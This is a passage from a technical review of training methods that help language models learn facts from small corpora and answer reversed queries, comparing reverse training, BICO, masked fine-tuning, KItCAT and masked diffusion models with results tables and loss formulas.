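Expanding a small corpus thousands of times takes a lot of compute, and the generated text can contain mistakes. Other remedies keep the documents as they are and change the training task. When a document states a fact once, ordinary next-token training teaches the model only one conditional probability for that fact, while reversing, hiding or corrupting parts of the sentence teaches it several.

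### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues train a model on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed copy it meets the end of the sentence first. They compared several kinds of reversal. Applied to "Oppenheimer was edited by Jennifer Lame", three of them would give:

| Kind of reversal | Training text |
|---|---|
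| Word by word | Lame Jennifer by edited was Oppenheimer |
| Keeping names whole | Jennifer Lame by edited was Oppenheimer |
| Random segments | by Jennifer Lame / was edited / Oppenheimer |

A program has to find the names in a text to keep them whole, but reversing random segments doesn't require this step because the method cuts the text at random places. It makes new cuts each time the model trains on the text. Golovneva and colleagues compare reversed text to a second language, which the model can distinguish from ordinary English by its word order.

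Training on reversed text works more reliably when the reversal keeps names whole. In a test with invented code names, ordinary training scored 0% on reverse queries. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% when the names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five, while keeping names whole scored 100% at every length. If a name appears in the reversed text only as "Lame Jennifer", the model probably has trouble connecting it with "Jennifer Lame".

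Descriptions cause the same problem. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the invented celebrities:

| Llama-2 7B | Name first, forward query | Name first, reverse query | Description first, forward query | Description first, reverse query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversal with names whole | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversal in random segments | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

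In the last column, the model must produce a description. Keeping names whole doesn't help there, because the description is still broken into single words. Segments of up to 25 tokens often keep most of the description intact.

On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, a model trained with reversal that kept names whole could name 99.0% of people from all six facts about them, up from 0.0%. But it almost never named the right person from a birth date alone, which often fits several people. Golovneva and colleagues also attribute this failure to the name's position in the reversed biography. The name comes after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from those facts together, which is another case of the fixed-order problem.

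Reversing text during pre-training also helped slightly, in models of 1.4 billion parameters. Given the parent of a celebrity, a model trained on a trillion tokens in both directions named the celebrity 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. With ten tries per question, the scores were 10.4% and 3.9%. The improvement may have been small because only 5% of the reversed text kept names whole. Finding the names in all of the text would have taken too much computation.

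### Letting the model see later words

Another remedy is to let the model use later words in the text while it trains, instead of reordering the text. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first tested this with GLM, a family of models that can train either by predicting the next token, like GPT, or by filling in a missing stretch of text using the words on both sides.

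Researchers fine-tuned GLM models with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters on facts about celebrities, each stated with the name first. After next-token training, both models scored 0% on reverse queries. After training to fill in gaps instead, the smaller model scored 88% on reverse queries and the larger one 74%. Compared with next-token training, forward accuracy was about three points higher in the smaller model and about nine points lower in the larger one. Because the models and facts were the same, this is good evidence that the training task contributes to the reversal curse.

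Llama has no gap-filling mode, so Lv and colleagues built one, called BICO. It works as follows:

1. During training, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Llama has only ever looked backwards, so BICO encodes the distance to a later token as if that token came earlier.
2. BICO blanks out 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts only those.
3. About half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction. Without them, the model tended to ramble instead of ending its answers.
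4. After training, the model goes back to reading from left to right.

BICO raised accuracy on reverse queries from 0% to 68.3% for Llama 7B and to 71.7% for Llama 13B, and slightly raised forward accuracy. But it didn't work for facts stated with the description first, where training made the right description more likely but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suggest that many descriptions of a person are plausible to a model, so no single one stands out. Random segments reached 70% on the same kind of fact, so the failure is avoidable.

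The benefit was also smaller outside the celebrity data. After training on ordinary mathematics problems, Llama 7B solved 6.5% of reversed problems with BICO and 5.3% without it. In a reversed problem, the model receives the answer and has to find one of the original quantities.

BICO always hides about the same share of the text, whereas Kitouni and colleagues, who made the factorization argument, hid a different random share each time. Sometimes the model predicts a single hidden word from all the others, and sometimes it predicts nearly every word from one or two that may be anywhere in the text. Over many passes, it therefore trains to predict words in many of the possible orders, not just left to right. Jeon and colleagues report that models trained this way had less trouble with reversal in controlled tests, and describe them as close relatives of masked diffusion models.

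### Restoring a masked document

Masked fine-tuning gets a similar effect without changing the model's attention. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, put a copy of the document with some words hidden in the prompt and train the model to write out the original. (Earlier versions of the paper had the title *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*.) For the sentence about *Oppenheimer*, a training example might look like this:

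| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt, not included in the loss | Restore the hidden words: "____ was edited ____ Jennifer Lame." |
| Target, included in the loss | "Oppenheimer was edited by Jennifer Lame." |

The model writes the target from left to right as usual. But when it predicts "Oppenheimer", the prompt already contains "Jennifer Lame", so this example trains the reverse direction. Another time the prompt might hide her name and show the film's title, which trains the forward direction. The loss is

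loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | masked copy, tokens 1 to t−1)

This loss differs from the ordinary next-token loss only in the masked copy to the right of the bar. The share of tokens hidden in that copy varies at random between 5% and 95%.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on the invented celebrities, 100 invented biographies, and 94 short Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The table gives the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. Its last row is for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of similar size. Only the third row used paraphrases.

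| Llama 3.1 8B, except last row | Celebrities, name first, reverse | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 12.7% |
| Next-token training | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Next-token training with paraphrases | 0.4% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Reverse training, names whole | 12.5% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 60.9% | 42.5% |
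| Masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, masked training | 91.3% | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |

Masked fine-tuning worked better than training on paraphrases for the Wikipedia articles, and about as well for forward questions about the biographies. It also worked on reverse questions, where paraphrases that kept the original order hardly helped. Three other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results.

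Two checks suggest that the improvement comes from the clues in the masked copy. When Pan and colleagues replaced that copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the prompt still changed each time. When they masked nothing, the method failed completely, because the model could copy the document from the prompt without learning it.

The Wikipedia scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The articles are only about 120 tokens long, and Pan and colleagues told the question writer to take its clues word for word from the passage, which makes the questions easier than the ones real users ask.

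They also reported each model's accuracy at its best point in training, judged on the test itself. This mostly favored the ordinary method, whose accuracy peaked early and then declined. Its fitted final accuracy on forward Wikipedia questions was 24.1%, compared with 37.7% at its best point, while masked fine-tuning still reached 93.3%, so the choice of checkpoint can't explain the gap between the two methods.

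Reverse training did much worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' tests, where a similar model scored 89.7% on reverse queries about celebrities. One reason may be that Pan and colleagues left the data's 30 paraphrases of each fact out of their reverse training.

### Corrupting the text but not the answer

A model can also become less dependent on the exact words before a fact without seeing any later ones. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, replace some of the input tokens during training but still have the model predict the original next token. A model might read "Editing was irrigation by" and have to continue with "Jennifer". The loss is

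loss = −Σ log P(true token t | corrupted tokens before t)

The replacements change with every pass through the documents. If the model can't rely on the last few words, it may learn to use earlier ones, such as the film's title at the start of the article.

Pulivarthi and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption. The simplest, replacing words with random tokens, had the highest average on Mistral 7B:

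| Mistral 7B, share of answers judged correct | First technical book | Second technical book | Invented companies | Wikipedia facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Next-token training | 29.7% | 14.6% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| Hiding words | 38.3% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 25.9% |
| Random replacements | 43.5% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 27.7% |

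Ordinary training raised the average by less than four points, while random replacements raised it by about fourteen. Even with random replacements, the model got more than 70% of the questions wrong. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all the essential information, and some questions ask for more than one fact, such as who founded a company and what that person did before.

The other models gained far less. With random replacements, the average rose from 17.8% to 18.5% for Qwen3 14B and from 13.9% to 14.4% for Llama-2 7B. With the kind of corruption that worked best for each model, the averages reached only 19.9% and 14.9%. The large improvement on Mistral is therefore a poor guide to what other models would gain.

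On the invented companies, training on the original documents with words hidden scored 26.8%, while ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text scored 22.4%. In another comparison, tenfold paraphrasing scored 27.4%, about the same as hiding words. Tenfold expansion with EntiGraph, which writes about pairs of entities, scored 36.1%. Combining EntiGraph with hidden words raised the score to 53.1%, so hiding words works best as an addition to rewritten text.

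Pulivarthi and colleagues didn't test reversal, and there is little reason to expect much improvement, because when a sentence puts the film before its editor, the model still never predicts the film from the editor's name.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* also finds that adding noise to the input helps left-to-right models when training text is scarce, but they still perform worse than models that fill in masked text in any order.

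### Why masked diffusion models can reverse facts

A masked diffusion language model starts its answer as a row of hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. Its training loss, as given by Pan and colleagues, is the average over many random maskings of

(1/t) × Σ −log P(hidden token | partly hidden text)

where the sum covers only the hidden tokens and t is the share of tokens hidden. Dividing by t gives extra weight to texts with few hidden tokens, which would otherwise contribute little to the loss.

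Even without fine-tuning, LLaDA was better than GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line in famous Chinese poems, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model overall. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, LLaDA also learned new documents without training on paraphrases of them, and it answered most questions in both directions.

Jeon and colleagues point out that training a model to fill in gaps anywhere does not by itself explain how it could reverse facts. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "____ is B", which trains the model to recover A when B is on the right. The reverse query, "B is ____", also has A as its answer, but B is on the left, and the model has never trained on that arrangement.

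They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. When the model fills a gap, the word B adds this much to the score of A:

contribution = α × Y(A, B)

When a model fills in a blank, the stored number Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A as the answer, and the attention weight α determines how much the blank draws on B. In most modern models, a word's position affects α but not Y. Training the model to predict A in "____ is B" raises Y(A, B). Filling the blank in "B is ____" uses the same number, so the model can recover A there if α is large enough.

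This can also be expressed with gradients. As the section on theory explained, a training step helps with a query when the two gradients have a positive inner product. For the stored numbers that belong to B, Jeon and colleagues show that this product is

α_forward × α_reverse × (p_forward − a) · (p_reverse − a)

Each p lists the model's probabilities for all words, and a is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. Suppose there are four names, each with probability 1/4, and the gap gives B half its attention in both sentences. The product is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Jeon and colleagues prove that this product is always positive, whereas it was zero in Zhu and colleagues' simplest left-to-right model.

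Jeon and colleagues found support for the explanation by training one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only. With sequences of ten tokens, a left-to-right model scored 99.8% forward and 0.0% in reverse, while a masked diffusion model scored 99.3% forward and 43.1% in reverse.

Changing only how the diffusion model encodes positions greatly affected its reverse accuracy. Accuracy fell to 11.5% when a word's position altered the information the model extracts from it, and rose to 99.8% with a method that only adds a fixed adjustment for distance to the attention scores. The theory predicts this result because it relies on the model extracting the same information from a word wherever the word appears.

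The proof that the attention carries over relies on a statistical assumption that Jeon and colleagues haven't confirmed for practical models. Their theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent". But when they fine-tuned LLaDA on facts about parents in one order, the probability of the right name in the other order rose steadily, though it stayed below the probability in the trained order.

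### Where diffusion models still fail

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found larger gaps. (The 2025 study of famous spouses is by a different group, He, He and colleagues.) They trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts in the form "A's parent is B", then on the question "A's parent is whom?" with B as the answer. They tested it with four questions, and compared it with a version trained by their own method, DiffER:

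| Question | Right answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |

He et al. conclude that diffusion models still have the reversal curse, but much of the drop must come from unfamiliar wording. The model did worse on "Whose child is A?" than on either reverse question, even though that question gives A and asks for B, as in training. The 92.0% baseline is also generous, because the question used to measure it nearly repeats one the model trained on.

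DiffER hides whole names instead of parts of them, because about 27% of the model's errors were names put together wrongly. It also adds exercises on inverse relations and 200 facts stated in both orders. Together, these changes raised the three low scores by only one to four points.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues may explain why wording matters so much. They gave LLaDA sentences with the subject and the answer hidden, then restored parts of the internal state it would have had with the subject visible. Restoring the first nine layers recovered about 94% of the lost probability of the answer, almost all of it through their effect on the subject's tokens.

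Researchers found that the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible. The next few feed-forward layers then use this combination of entity and wording to retrieve the fact. If a question uses different wording or starts from the other entity, the combination changes and the model may not retrieve the fact.

Guo and colleagues therefore edited each fact in both directions and also fitted each edit to several versions of the sentence with different words hidden. Accuracy on reverse questions then rose from just over 20% to 63.2% in LLaDA and to 83.6% in Dream, another diffusion model.

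### Separate entries for the two directions

In April 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested what masked training has to include for a model to answer reverse queries. They compared BERT-Large, which reads in both directions, with a version of Gemma 3 4B fine-tuned with masking. For their simplest dataset, they trained small models from scratch. Models trained on next-token prediction scored near 0% on reverse queries throughout.

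They then repeated the masked training but never masked the source, the entity that comes first in the training sentence. The model therefore never had to predict the source from the target.

| Reverse queries | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
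| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

To name the source later, the model must therefore sometimes predict it during training, because reading in both directions is not enough. On the artificial facts, every version of masked fine-tuning that sometimes hid the source had some success. BERT-style training worked reliably only when it sometimes hid the source and sometimes hid the target.

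A further test with BERT-style training also suggests that seeing a word as context doesn't teach a model to produce it, even in the forward direction. The model saw the target in every training example but never had to predict it, and it scored 0% when asked to complete the sentences it had trained on.

The successful models named the source only when it fit the relation, so they had learned more than that the two names belong together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

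Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that a model stores a fact and its reverse together. They compared the feed-forward layers' states just before the model answered a forward or a reverse query, and found them far apart. With masked fine-tuning, a linear probe couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to an unrelated fact. With BERT-style training, the probe mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

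Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. This is plausible but not certain. The two queries contain different names and call for different answers, so the model's internal states would differ somewhat even if it used one shared fact for both. A linear probe could also miss a more complicated link between the two directions, as the researchers acknowledge.

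The conclusion fits Jeon and colleagues' theory better than it might seem. In that theory, "____ is B" and "B is ____" share an entry because both recover A from B. Recovering B from A uses a different entry, Y(B, A). Masked training fills in both entries without deriving either from the other.

The scores don't show that BERT-style training is better than masked fine-tuning. The tests on the language datasets compared BERT-Large (340 million parameters) with Gemma (4 billion), and the two models also differ in design and pre-training. On the artificial facts, where neither model had any pre-training, the two methods did equally well.

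Many of the training facts also appeared in both orders, which may have taught the models how reversed sentences work. Pan and colleagues' celebrity data had no facts in both orders, and the Llama models still scored above 90% on reverse queries after masked fine-tuning. So examples in both orders are not always necessary, but it is unclear why Gemma did so much worse with them.

### Choosing between the methods

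The methods help with different problems:

| Method | Questions about documents | Reversal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | Sometimes | Yes, if names and phrases stay whole | Twice as much text to train on |
| BICO | Not tested | Yes, for facts with the name first | Changes to the model's attention during training |
| Masked fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | About twice the computation per training step |
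| KItCAT | Yes, but by very different amounts | Not tested | About 1.5 times the training computation |
| Masked diffusion models | Yes | Partly | A different base model and slower generation |

Reverse training is the only left-to-right method here that has been tested broadly on standard benchmarks. Golovneva and colleagues' model pre-trained with random-segment reversal averaged 48.8% on nine of them. A model given the same amount of computation but twice as much original text averaged 49.4%, and one given the same original text without the reversed copies averaged 47.5%. Adding reversed copies therefore improved the average, but adding more original text improved it slightly more. These results are for pre-training and may not hold for fine-tuning on a few documents.

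Each training step of masked fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles needed about 199 trillion arithmetic operations instead of 92 trillion, and 51 gigabytes of memory instead of 38. But each step took only about a fifth longer, and the method needs no paraphrases.

Pan and colleagues say that masked fine-tuning also converges more than twice as fast as the alternatives, but in their fitted curves it approaches its final accuracy more slowly than training on paraphrases does. Because its final accuracy is much higher, it still takes only about 350 steps to pass 63%, the accuracy at which the paraphrase run levels off. The paraphrase run itself takes about 430 steps to get within 5% of that level.

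KItCAT takes even less compute. Pulivarthi and colleagues estimate that training on the company documents with words hidden took a total of 30 quadrillion operations, compared with 20 quadrillion for ordinary training and 198 quadrillion for tenfold paraphrasing. KItCAT is easy to add to an existing training run, but a company should test it on its own model first because Qwen and Llama-2 gained little from it.

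Masked diffusion models require the largest change, since a company would have to replace its model. According to Pan and colleagues, they also can't reuse earlier computation as they generate an answer, so long answers take a lot of computation. However, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that in pre-training they can go through the same data up to 100 times and benefit almost as much as from new data, compared with about four times for left-to-right models. Left-to-right models still do better when little computation is available.

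Masked fine-tuning currently looks like the best of these methods for someone with a small set of documents and an existing chat model, because it helps with both curses and doesn't need a second model to write text. The evidence comes mostly from short passages, and the method can still fail on most reverse questions, as it did when Gemma scored 16.7% on nonsense comparisons. Pan and colleagues found that masked fine-tuning also improved training on mathematics problems, but they report no test of how much older knowledge a model loses.
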